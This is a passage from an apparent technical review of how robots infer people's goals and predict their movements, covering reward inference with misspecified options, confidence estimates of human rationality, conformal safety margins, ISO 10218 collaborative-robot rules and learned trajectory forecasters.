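In the hidden-cup example, the person takes the bowl because it is the only thing in sight to drink from. A robot that assumes they can see the cup will raise the probability of cereal to 0.881 after one move towards the bowl. If it knew the cup was hidden, it would expect the same move from someone who wants a drink as from someone who wants cereal, so the move would not change its estimate.

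*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines a robot's mistakes about the choice set, the options a person was choosing among. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. The robot assumes they also considered a cheaper pack with more peanuts, and infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

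Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of error in simulated grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person picked the best route from their own options, and the robot inferred their reward function from that single choice. Learning from one choice resembles judging a partner's goal more closely than learning from thousands of recorded actions does. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average, compared with a robot that knew the person's true options, over 24 trials of each kind.

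| Options the robot assumes | Is the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some of the person's, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's, plus others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's, plus others | No | 2.06 |

A negative number means that the error helped. The median loss was zero in every row, so the high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. In these cases the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad one. The robot's list of the person's options left out the worse routes and included better ones that the person did not have. The person's choice therefore looked like the worst available, and the robot inferred that they wanted to walk through lava and take as long as possible.

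A robot in a workshop could make a milder version of this mistake. If its camera misses a wet patch on the floor, a worker who walks around the patch seems to have rejected the shorter route, and the robot may conclude that they are heading for something along the detour. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since the worst errors occurred only when the robot's list left out some of the person's real options. A robot might also ask the person when their choice seems implausible.

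### When many options are nearly the same

Even when the robot's list of options is correct, the noisily rational model can also mispredict people because it treats every route as a separate choice, however similar some of them are. Suppose there are two equally good ways round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model predicts that people will go left half the time. Adding two routes on the right that are almost the same as the existing one lowers that prediction to a quarter, although the person still faces much the same choice.

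Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a model that corrects for this. It divides each route's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar routes there are:

P(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route) / (total similarity to all routes)

Three near-copies then count as roughly one option. If no two routes resemble each other, the formula reduces to the ordinary noisily rational model.

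The researchers tested the two models online with 80 people, excluding three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a route on the left and a route on the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group had two extra routes on the right. The noisily rational model predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, and the new model predicted 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which differed statistically significantly from the noisily rational model's prediction but not from the new model's. But the second group had only 37 people, too few to show that the new model is exactly right, and the extra routes may have slightly reduced the share going left.

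This error can reverse a robot's conclusion about what people prefer. When there were three routes on the right, 41 per cent went left, which the noisily rational model can explain only by giving the left-hand route about twice the weight of each right-hand one. A robot using this model would infer a clear preference for the left, although the first group had slightly preferred the right.

The same problem affects any robot that estimates probabilities by sampling possible arm movements. There may be hundreds of slightly different ways to reach through open space and only a few ways to squeeze between two jugs. If the robot counts each sampled movement as a separate option, it will overestimate how much a person who reaches between the jugs wants what is behind them. Bobu and colleagues also applied their model to demonstrations that people gave a robot arm with seven joints. They report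 more robust inferences but had no record of the demonstrators' true preferences to check them against.

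## Can a robot notice that its model of a person has stopped working?

A robot can be nearly certain of a person's goal while its model of that person is badly wrong. In the spoon example, the robot became 99 per cent sure that the goal was the cup, although its model made every pull very unlikely for both the cup and the bowl. Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to sum to one, which removes this sign of a poor fit. A robot that also tracks how unlikely the pulls were before rescaling can detect the poor fit and become more cautious.

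### Treating β as unknown

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, measured the fit through β. They treated it as the robot's confidence in its model, whatever the reason for a poor fit. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every action:

b′(β) ∝ P(a | s, g, β) × b(β)

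The robot can estimate β with the same Bayes update it uses for the goal. Suppose it knows that a person wants the cup on the left, and it starts with three equally likely values of β. The person's hand moves left three times and then right twice, perhaps to avoid a spill that the robot's camera has missed.

| Moves so far | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 | Chance that the next move is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
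| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 12% |
| Three left | 5% | 18% | 77% | 3% |
| Three left, one right | 49% | 51% | 0.1% | 18% |
| Three left, two right | 78% | 22% | under 0.001% | 25% |

The last column averages the predictions for the three values of β. A robot with β fixed at 5 would still put the chance of another move to the right at about 1 in 24,000 and might send its own arm there.

The robot predicts further ahead by repeating the calculation step by step, which gives a probability for every place at every future moment. These probabilities form a narrow band towards the goal when β is high and spread in all directions when it is low. Between updates, the robot also evens out its belief about β a little, so that old evidence gradually loses influence.

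The robot can estimate the goal and β together. In the spoon example, if it considers β values of 0.1 and 1, it becomes almost certain after five pulls back that β is 0.1, and it gives the cup a probability of about 60 per cent instead of 99. The robot still doesn't know about the spoon, but if it helps only when a goal's probability is above 90 per cent, it would stop pushing towards the cup.

### A quadcopter and 48 walks

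Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated quadcopter crossing a room where someone was walking. The planner rejected any position where the chance of a collision at that moment was above 1 per cent. It also left room for the aircraft's drift from its planned path, using an upper limit calculated separately in advance.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against three versions of the quadcopter. One version estimated β, another fixed it at 0.05, and the third fixed it at 10.

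| Walk | Closest distance to the person | Quadcopter's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Around a coffee spill the robot did not know about | Usually largest with estimated β | Shortest with estimated β |
| To two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with estimated β |

The version with a β of 0.05 came closer to people at the spill, even though it was set to have the least confidence in its model. This may be because its predictions spread the probability of where the person would be so thinly over the room that few single places passed the 1 per cent limit.

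The limit is also weaker than it sounds because it applies to each moment separately. A path with a 1 per cent risk at each of ten moments could carry a total risk of nearly 10 per cent. Fisac and colleagues argue that the risks at neighbouring moments overlap heavily and that constant replanning removes most of the remaining risk, but they acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic. They also demonstrated the method by flying a real quadcopter around a person, but reported no measurements. The method assumes that people don't react to the aircraft, and the recorded walkers had no chance to react to it.

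### The region a driver could enter

Recomputing the predicted positions whenever β changes can be too slow for a car. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, computed them in advance as reachable sets. A reachable set is the region another driver could enter within the next few seconds using any steering and acceleration in a given range. They trained a neural network to store one set for each range, and a collision check took about 4 milliseconds.

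The ranges come from Trajectron++, a trajectory forecaster that outputs a mean and a variance for the driver's future controls. The program divides the variance by β, which lies between 0.03 and 1. When the driver does something the forecaster gave a low probability, β falls and the region grows. At β = 0.03, the standard deviation is nearly six times as large as at β = 1.

They tested this on two scenes in which they expected the forecaster to fail. In one, a car made a U-turn from the right-hand lane as the automated car approached at 21 metres a second. When the automated car estimated β, it detected the conflict 52 metres before the stop line and braked gently to a halt. Without β, it detected the conflict at 10 metres and crashed, because stopping from that speed takes 22 metres even at the simulated car's hardest braking. In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign, and again only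 the car that estimated β avoided a crash.

The researchers tuned the lower limit of β by hand on these same two scenes, and neither scene shows how often the car would brake unnecessarily. Each region also covers only the central 7.5 per cent of the probability for each control, a cut-off they chose so that the regions resembled the forecaster's usual output. The regions therefore cover far less than a worst-case shield, which would guard against everything the driver could physically do.

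### What a low β leaves open

A low β means only that the person's actions fit the model badly. The person may be careless, may want something that isn't on the robot's list, or may be avoiding an obstacle the robot hasn't seen. The robot's camera may also be misaligned, so that it places their hand 10 centimetres from where it is. Giving the person more room is a sensible first response in all these cases, but the lasting fix depends on the cause. A misaligned camera needs to be realigned, while learning a new goal from someone who is only being careless would make the robot's predictions worse.

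The pattern of errors over time can help a robot tell why its model is failing. A person's slips tend to go in different directions, while someone heading for an object missing from the robot's list of possible goals keeps departing from its predictions in the same way. A sensor fault may cause errors with every person the robot meets. But a detour around a spill and the start of a walk to an unlisted goal can look identical for several steps.

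A high β can mislead too. When the user who reverses left and right wants the cup, they push steadily towards the bowl. These pushes perfectly match the robot's predictions for someone who wants the bowl, so the robot raises both its estimate of β and its confidence in the wrong goal.

### Does any hypothesis explain this?

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β to test the robot's whole set of hypotheses. The robot finds the most probable β under each hypothesis, and if all of these values fall below a threshold, it judges the set inadequate. It can then ask the person what they meant, or ignore the input and carry on.

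Their robot arm carried a cup from a shelf to a table. Its hypotheses were different weightings of three features: smooth movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. β depends on the scale of the costs, so the researchers gave every set of weights the same overall size to make β comparable across hypotheses.

Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When their task was to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right hypothesis with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When their task was to keep the cup away from their own body, which the robot had no feature for, β was low under every hypothesis.

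The test failed when the person started in a different position. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. The test also came close to a false alarm when people had to keep the cup near the table. The ideal path under the robot's cost function dropped to the table immediately, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy, although all 12 demonstrations together pointed to the right hypothesis.

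Bobu and colleagues had another 12 people correct the moving arm by pushing it. This needed a faster test, which compares each push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down. Twisting the gripper to keep the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but a much smaller push could have lowered it as much, so the robot estimates a low β and learns little from the correction.

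When the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting, the version with the test ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β, and people reported fewer unwanted changes. When the robot had the feature, the two did about equally well. Participants did not feel that the robot with the test understood them any better. This is reasonable, because the test only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing.

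### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction needs no theory of why people act as they do. The designer takes any predictor, runs it on recorded movements it was not trained on, and notes the largest error in each recording. With N recordings and a target coverage of 90 per cent, the margin is the error that ranks

k = ⌈0.9 (N + 1)⌉

from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recordings, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.6 metres, the robot stays at least 0.6 metres, plus its usual clearance, from every predicted position. A new person's whole path will then stay within 0.6 metres of the prediction at least 90 per cent of the time. With only eight recordings, k is 9, and no finite margin carries the guarantee.

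The guarantee holds however bad the predictor is, because a worse predictor gets a wider margin, but it holds only on average across people and occasions. If one worker in ten has an unusual gait, the predictor could fail for that worker every day and still meet the 90 per cent guarantee. An estimate of β responds to the person in front of the robot, but it has no stated error rate unless the model behind it is right.

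### When people react to the robot

Coverage also depends on new encounters resembling the recorded ones, but changing the margin changes how the robot behaves and how people respond. If a car keeps a narrower margin, it passes closer to pedestrians, who then step aside in ways that don't appear in recordings made with a more cautious car. New recordings lead to a new margin, which changes the car's behaviour again.

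Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a pedestrian who moved away from an approaching car, and gave the car a predictor that ignored this reaction. With margins based on a single set of recordings, coverage fell to near zero against a target of 90 per cent. Measuring the errors again after each change of plan also gave almost no coverage at first, though it recovered once the margin settled. Their own method adds an allowance for the reaction:

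next margin ≥ latest measured error + sensitivity × change in the car's plan

Coverage then stayed at the target. The margin settled at about 0.78 metres, compared with 0.54 for the single-calibration methods that failed, so the car had to take a longer route to keep its guarantee. The sensitivity is a limit on how far people's paths can shift when the car's plan changes by a given amount. A simulation has this limit built in, but somebody would have to measure it for real pedestrians, and one child running after a ball could exceed it.

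Using simulated vehicles, Binny and Dixit (2025) found in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that reactions can also make a margin too wide. They compared calibrating the margin once with adjusting it over repeated rounds of driving and measuring errors.

| Test | Predictions allowed to miss | Missed, single calibration | Missed, repeated | Missed, repeated with retrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
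| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

With two vehicles, the single calibration made the car so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. It reached its destination safely in 90.5 per cent of trials, compared with about 97 per cent for the repeated versions. With three vehicles, the single calibration produced margins that were far too narrow. Repeating the calibration does not always lead to stable margins. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, they began to shift again when the researchers ran more rounds.

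*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) makes up for the shortage of real encounters by simulating how people would respond to the robot's latest plan, then recalculating the margin and the plan in turn. Its coverage for real crowds therefore depends on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones.

### Safety without guessing intent

Factory robots have a fallback that works even when their predictions are wrong. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for these robots, includes the rules for collaborative robots from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists three kinds of collaboration under the standard: guiding the robot by hand, monitoring speed and separation, and limiting power and force.

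Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to be able to stop before a person could reach it. The distance this requires is roughly

w (r + v/a) + v r + v²/(2a) + m

Here w is the person's speed, v the robot's speed, r its reaction time, a its braking rate and m an allowance for measurement error. The table uses illustrative values of 0.1 seconds for r, 5 metres per second squared for a and 0.2 metres for m.

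| Robot speed | Distance needed if the person may approach at 1.6 m/s | Distance needed if the person will stand still |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.22 m | 0.58 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.40 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.28 m |

With a worker 0.6 metres away, this robot can move at 0.5 metres a second, a third of its top speed. It has to stop if the worker comes within 0.36 metres. If it could predict with certainty that the worker would stand still, it could run at full speed. But if the prediction was wrong, the worker could cover 0.64 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot takes to stop, and they would collide.

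Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that standard controllers, which assume the person keeps a constant velocity, cause unnecessary halts. Their controller uses the person's measured acceleration to calculate how close the robot and the person would get during a worst-case stop. This method predicts movement over a very short time and does not require an estimate of the person's goal.

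Limiting contact force lets the robot work within touching distance of a person, but also slows it down. If the contact behaves like a spring, the peak force is v√(Mk), where v is the relative speed at contact, M is the combined effective mass of the robot and the body part, and k is the stiffness. With 4 kilograms and 40,000 newtons per metre, a limit of 100 newtons allows only 0.25 metres per second. A lighter or padded arm can move faster, regardless of what the person intends.

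The new edition also changes which functions a robot's safety can depend on. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes an added function that continuously monitors the speed of the robot's parts, as well as motion limits that can change while the robot works. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements* lists fault detection and minimum separation distances among the subjects of Part 2, which covers complete robot installations. According to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, each safety function now needs a reliability level, called a performance level, based on the risk in the particular application. The old edition often required level d for all of them.

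None of these descriptions lists intent prediction as a safety function or rules it out, so its status under the 2025 edition is unsettled. Reliability would be the obstacle in any case. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, watching 100 reaches an hour, is wrong about once an hour. Most of those errors would be harmless, but the error rate is still very far from the level d limit.

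A designer can avoid the question by using prediction only to choose the robot's plan and having a separate safety function check speed and distance. If the prediction is right, the robot picks a route far enough from the worker to run fast. If it is wrong, the safety function slows or stops the robot, and the worker loses a few seconds. But ISO 10218 covers only industrial settings, and ISO (2025) lists public access among the conditions outside the scope of Part 2, so a robot in a home or on a pavement needs a fallback based on something other than that standard.

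## Do forecasters trained on data predict people better than models of rational agents?

A robot can slow down or back off when it detects that its model of a person is failing, but it will have to do so less often if the model is good. Most of the robots described so far treat people as rational agents, who choose actions that serve their goals. Many engineers who work on automated vehicles instead use trajectory forecasters, which are trained on recorded movement to output likely future paths without assuming that people have goals.

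### Planning against a learned reward

A rational-agent model of a driver usually starts with a reward function:

reward = θ₁ × progress + θ₂ × closeness to other cars + …

The computer learns the weights θ from recorded driving by inverse optimal control, as in the work on predicting reaches. It then predicts what a driver will do by planning the drive with the highest reward from the driver's current position. The robot's own plan can be an input, since it affects how close the cars will get.

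Suppose a robot car could merge in front of another driver. The driver gets 3 points for progress by keeping speed and 2 by braking. If the robot merges, the driver loses 4 points for closeness at full speed and 0.5 if they brake.

| Robot's move | Driver keeps speed | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 3 | 2 |
| Merges in front | −1 | 1.5 |

The model predicts that the driver will brake for a merging car, even if nobody in the recordings ever merged. This prediction holds even when the learned weights are far off, because braking stays the better choice unless the learned weight on closeness is less than 29 per cent of the true one. But if some drivers refuse to let robots in and the designer included no feature for that, the model cannot represent them. As the theorems on wrong human models showed, more data may not fix this kind of error.

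### How a forecaster works

A forecaster has far more adjustable numbers, often millions, and learns nearly everything from recordings. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current forecaster called ModeSeq. Its input is a map and the recent positions, speeds, headings and sizes of the road users in the scene. One neural network summarizes this input, and another uses the summary to predict six possible paths for a chosen road user, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

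The main difficulty in training is that each recording shows only one future. If half the cars at a junction turn left and half turn right, a network that must predict a single path will learn to predict one straight ahead, between the two. The usual remedy is winner-take-all training, in which the network predicts several paths and only the one closest to the recorded path is corrected. But the predicted paths can still bunch together, and the network's confidence scores are then of little use for judging which path is most likely.

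ModeSeq predicts paths one at a time, each based on the ones before it. In training, the earliest path that comes within a set distance of the recorded one counts as correct. Training lowers the confidence of all the others, including any that were also close, which pushes them towards different manoeuvres. This reduced the share of road users for whom all six paths missed from 15.0 to 14.6 per cent, compared with winner-take-all training of the same network, but raised the average error of the best path by just over a centimetre.

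### What the error measures reward

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| minADE | Average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the forecast paths |
| minFDE | Distance at the final moment only, again for the closest path |
| Miss rate | Share of road users for whom no path came close enough, with a tolerance that grows with time and speed |
| mAP | Whether the paths with high confidence are the ones that come close, averaged over kinds of movement |
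| Brier-minFDE | minFDE plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the closest path |

Mean average precision (mAP) is averaged over eight kinds of movement, including going straight, turning left, making a U-turn and standing still. The score therefore reflects poor forecasts of the few cars that turn, even though many more go straight.

In a 2024 contest on Waymo's driving data, ModeSeq won the track for forecasters that do not use laser scans. A faster version, Parallel ModeSeq, won Waymo's 2025 contest on forecasting interacting road users, in which each of the six forecasts covers all of these users at once.

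| Road user | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | Miss rate, interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.68 m | 1.40 m | 11.3% | 28.4% |
| Pedestrian | 0.34 m | 0.71 m | 7.8% | 36.0% |
| Cyclist | 0.69 m | 1.41 m | 17.1% | 49.0% |
| All | 0.57 m | 1.18 m | 12.0% | 37.8% |

The overall mAP was 0.47 in the first contest and 0.29 in the second, where 1 is perfect. So forecasting how people will respond to one another is still much harder than forecasting one person alone.

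These distances understate a forecaster's error, because they count only the best of six paths and a robot doesn't know in advance which one that is. On another benchmark, Argoverse 2, ModeSeq had a minFDE of 1.26 metres and a Brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty for giving the closest path a low probability, of 1.87. The difference of 0.61 would result if the closest path always had a probability of about 0.22. Six equally weighted paths would have added 0.69, so the probabilities were only slightly more informative than equal weights. Errors are much larger when a forecaster can predict only one path. One of the systems tested in *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) had a Brier-minFDE of 4.59 on Argoverse 2 with a single path, so its predictions ended at least 3.59 metres from the truth on average.

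### Walking in a straight line

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) showed that one of the simplest possible forecasters could beat neural networks at predicting pedestrians' movements. It took each person's last two positions and assumed that they would keep the same speed and direction. The comparison used video recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes. Each forecaster received up to 3.2 seconds of walking and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The networks trained on four scenes before predicting the fifth.

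| Forecaster | Average error | Endpoint error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED (neural network) | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| SR-LSTM (neural network) | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Constant velocity, best of 20 guesses | 0.28 m | 0.56 m |
| Social GAN (neural network), best of 20 | 0.32 m | 0.60 m |
| SoPhie (neural network), best of 20 | 0.54 m | 1.15 m |

The 20 constant-velocity guesses differed only by random changes of direction. Taking the best of them cut the endpoint error by a third without any better information about the pedestrian, which shows how much variety alone can improve a best-of-many score.

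The networks did worst in the Hotel scene, where a basic network had an average error of 1.59 metres and the constant-velocity model 0.27. The network had learned from the other four scenes, where most people walked across the picture, but most people at the hotel walked up or down it. When the researchers trained it on relative movements and rotated the recordings at random, its error at the hotel fell to 0.30 metres. But Social GAN beat the best-of-20 constant-velocity model in three of the five scenes, so the simple model's lead came from the places that differed most from the training data.

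Schöller and colleagues also found that a network predicted just as well from the latest movement alone as from the full history. It did no better when it received the true future positions of the 12 nearest neighbours. They concluded that pedestrians' effects on each other are either too complex to predict or too small to matter on average. However, the average includes many people walking undisturbed, so it is weak evidence about the few seconds when someone steps around a robot, which is when the robot most needs a good prediction.

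Later benchmarks are harder for straight-line extrapolation. They include vehicles and cyclists, provide a map, and often require forecasts further ahead. In Argoverse 2, for example, forecasters get five seconds of movement and predict the next six, according to *PanguMotion* (2026). Learned forecasters have improved a lot on such data. In Waymo's contest for interacting road users, Parallel ModeSeq had a minFDE of 1.69 metres, compared with 5.03 metres for a simple neural-network baseline.

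Learned models also predict destinations better. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) reports that the predictions of a model of where walkers change direction included the right final destination 95 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for constant velocity. The learned model had an easier task, though, because it could predict several destinations at once. Constant-velocity models are still used over short distances. The robot planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) assumes constant velocity for pedestrians on straight paths.

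### What more data buys

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo measured how much forecasters improve with size. They trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models work like language models, but predict the next small movement instead of the next word. They take in five seconds of a scene and predict the movements of eight road users together for the next 11 seconds.

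The training loss, which measures how improbable the recorded movements were under the model, fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power. Forecasting errors for cars, pedestrians and cyclists also fell. But the improvement began to level off, perhaps because the models were approaching the limit of what anyone can predict from such data. Other possible causes are the limited dataset and the few features of the scene that the models received.

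With the same amount of computation, the best forecaster had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that a driving model needs more examples to learn uncommon manoeuvres, since most driving is routine. The small size is encouraging for a company with a fleet of cars, because a small model can run on board. The need for examples is a problem for designers of a kitchen robot, who may have only a few hours of recordings of people cooking with it.

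### A merge that depends on the other driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of model in a simulated driving task. A robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. A human driver starts behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot earns the most reward by moving into the left lane in front of the human, who will make room. If it waits for the human to pass, it loses time.

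The human was a program that planned five steps ahead. It wanted to make progress, stay in its lane and on the road, avoid other cars and drive smoothly, and it knew the robot's plan. Swamy and colleagues gave the robot one of three ways to learn:

- A rational-agent model used the same features and method of planning as the simulated human, and learned only the weights from recorded driving.
- A black-box model was a neural network that took in the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan, and predicted the human's plan.
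- A model-free learner had no model of the human at all, and adjusted the robot's driving by trial and error.

The rational-agent and black-box models first trained on recordings of the human driving alone. After this training, their predictions were very similar, but the rational-agent model already implied that the human would slow down if the robot moved in front, because its reward included avoiding collisions. The robot using it merged in front from the start and improved with more data. The black-box model's training data had no examples of the human reacting to anything, so its predictions hardly changed with the robot's plan, and the robot using it let the human pass.

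More data alone did not help the black-box model. Recordings in which the robot drove past at a steady speed showed only weak human reactions, and the network could not extrapolate to strong ones. Letting the robot collect its own data also failed. It never tried to merge, so it never saw the human make room, which would have given it a reason to try. The black-box model matched the rational-agent model only when trained on recordings of a robot that already drove optimally, and it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free learner used several orders of magnitude more data than either and never matched them.

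This comparison favoured the rational-agent model because its assumptions about the human were exactly right. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the simulated human in eight ways. Some versions had blind spots, planned only one step ahead, swerved whenever the robot angled towards their lane, panicked and stopped when another car came close behind, or tried to stay in front of the robot. The rational-agent model still did better at first in every case they reported. With enough data, the black-box model usually caught up but did not overtake it.

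This was partly luck. The rational-agent model overestimated how much the aggressive driver would slow down. The robot also planned only a few steps ahead, and over that short horizon an accurate model would have shown that merging wasn't worth it. Because of the wrong prediction, the robot merged anyway and earned more reward in the long run. The two errors cancelled out, but on a real road a robot that cuts in because it overestimates a driver's willingness to brake could cause a crash.

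When the researchers trained both models on the original human and tested them on the altered ones, the rational-agent model generally transferred better. But some of the altered humans drove more slowly, which made the merge easier.

Swamy and colleagues warn against generalising from one task with simulated people. In an earlier version of the experiment, the robot approached a driver from behind to get them to move over, and nearly any prediction led to the right plan. They therefore designed the merge to make the robot's influence matter. They also expect a black-box model to usually perform better eventually, given enough data of the right kind. The rational-agent model might have failed as the black-box model did if its first training had given it no aversion to collisions and its later data had contained no reactions.

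### Accurate forecasts and poor decisions

The merge experiment shows one way a robot can drive badly with a model that fits its recordings well. The effect of a forecasting error also depends on its direction. If a forecast puts a cyclist half a metre too far along their own lane, the error usually doesn't matter to a car in the next lane. A half-metre error sideways could lead to a collision, but both errors get the same score on the usual measures.

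Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, connected several forecasters to two planners and tested the combinations in simulated driving. One planner used only the most probable path of each road user, while the other prepared a separate plan for each of several paths and delayed choosing between them. Better forecasts did not always lead to better driving. Some models with up to 86 per cent fewer parameters drove as well as the full-sized versions or better. The researchers point out that a car makes a new forecast many times a second, and that forecasts that change abruptly can disrupt the planner. Benchmarks use only one forecast per scene, so they don't measure this. The scores of the best 100 entries on one benchmark, Argoverse 2, also differ by less than 15 centimetres.

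Baniodeh and colleagues found the opposite. When they fine-tuned their forecasters to drive a simulated car, the models trained with more computing power also had fewer failures. They attribute the difference to the fact that earlier studies compared models with different designs, whereas they changed only the scale. Both results can be true, because a bigger model of the same kind may drive better even though a lower error is a poor reason to choose one kind of model over another. They also counted it as a failure if the car got much further or much less far along the route than the human driver had, so their measure partly captured imitation rather than safety.

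In the tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the robot car did. This made the comparison between forecasters fair, but it hid any errors in predicting how people react. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) identifies this difference between recordings and live interaction as the main reason for the mismatch between forecasting error and driving performance. The difference accounted for 77 per cent of the mismatch with one planner and 70 per cent with another.

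### Forecasts that depend on the robot's plan

A forecaster can predict how people will react to the robot by taking the robot's intended movement as an input. For example, it can estimate what a driver will do if the robot merges, instead of making one prediction regardless of the robot's plan.

Suppose a car merges in one out of ten driving recordings, and drivers slow down 80 per cent of the time when a car starts to merge in front of them and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. An ordinary forecaster that can't tell in advance whether the robot will merge predicts a 12.5 per cent chance that the driver slows down (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05), so a robot relying on it will wait. A forecaster conditioned on the robot's plan predicts an 80 per cent chance if the robot merges, so the robot may go.

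But 80 per cent may be too high. People often merge because the other driver has already begun to make room. If that happened in half of the recorded merges, and drivers slowed down in 60 per cent of the rest, the total would still be 80 per cent. A robot that merges without waiting for the driver to make room should then expect only 60 per cent of drivers to give way. Recordings of people merging therefore can't fully show how drivers will respond to a robot that chooses its moments differently.

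Models that forecast everyone together can be adapted to predict how people would react to a robot's plan. In the system that Baniodeh and colleagues trained, each road user's next movement depends on the earlier movements of all eight road users. A designer could fix the robot's movements to a candidate plan, let the model generate everyone else's, and repeat this for each plan. The forecasts would still be only as good as the recorded reactions. The black-box model of Swamy and colleagues also took the robot's plan as an input, but learned to ignore it.

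### Language models as models of people

Language models are also trained on data, but mostly on text, so they can predict some human behaviour without recordings from the task. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang and Soh, 2023) tested a version of GPT-3.5 and the smaller FLAN-T5 by describing situations in words and asking how people would judge or respond to them.

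Both models had an average error of 0.74 on a five-point scale when predicting how socially appropriate a robot's action in a room was, slightly better than the 0.76 of a model trained for the task. GPT-3.5 also matched a specialised model at predicting how people's trust in a robot changes after they watch it work. However, its range of answers about social appropriateness was too narrow, so a robot that used such a model to form its beliefs about people would be too sure of how they will react.

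Both models failed at reasoning about space, answering wrongly in all 56 scenes where the robot's cleaning area clearly intruded on someone. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 got 15 right. One of its wrong answers gave the nearest person's distance from the robot as 0.53 metres but concluded that a cleaning area of 2 metres would not reach them. Rephrasing the prompt also reduced FLAN-T5's error on the trust questions from 0.211 to 0.165. Newer models may reason better about space, so these figures may not reflect the method's present limits.

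Zhang and Soh then used GPT-3.5's predictions to plan for a robot arm that passed dirty utensils to a person at a sink. The arm could handle everything except the knife, which it always dropped, so the plan depended on the person not trusting it with the knife. The planner had the arm fumble the scissors on purpose if the person had let it pass the first two items. In an interactive video survey with 65 people, 28 per cent let this robot pass the knife, compared with 64 per cent for a robot that always did its best.

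The planner's mistakes again involved physical details. When five people chose to fetch the egg whisk themselves, it predicted that they wouldn't trust the robot with the knife either, and offered it. All five accepted, because the knife's handle looked more like the handle of the spatula the robot had already passed. Zhang and Soh suggest using language models to predict whole steps of a task and other models for shape and movement. Fu and colleagues' robot arm divides the work similarly. A language model proposes goals, and the arm tests them against joystick movements.

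### Data, novelty and interaction

A forecaster trained on thousands of hours of recordings from similar places is the better choice for predicting where people will go if the robot does nothing unusual. Adding hand-written knowledge to such a forecaster improves it little. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* describes a hybrid that re-scores a forecaster's six predicted paths with logical rules, but only when the rules are likely to help. It reduced overall error on Argoverse 2 by 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and error for buses by up to 1.6 per cent.

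When data is scarce, as in most homes and workshops, a rational-agent model has the advantage because its designer has already built in most of the information it needs. Its assumptions have to be roughly right, and estimating β helps the robot detect when they are not. When someone is crossing an open floor, assuming constant velocity may be enough to predict their path for a few seconds.

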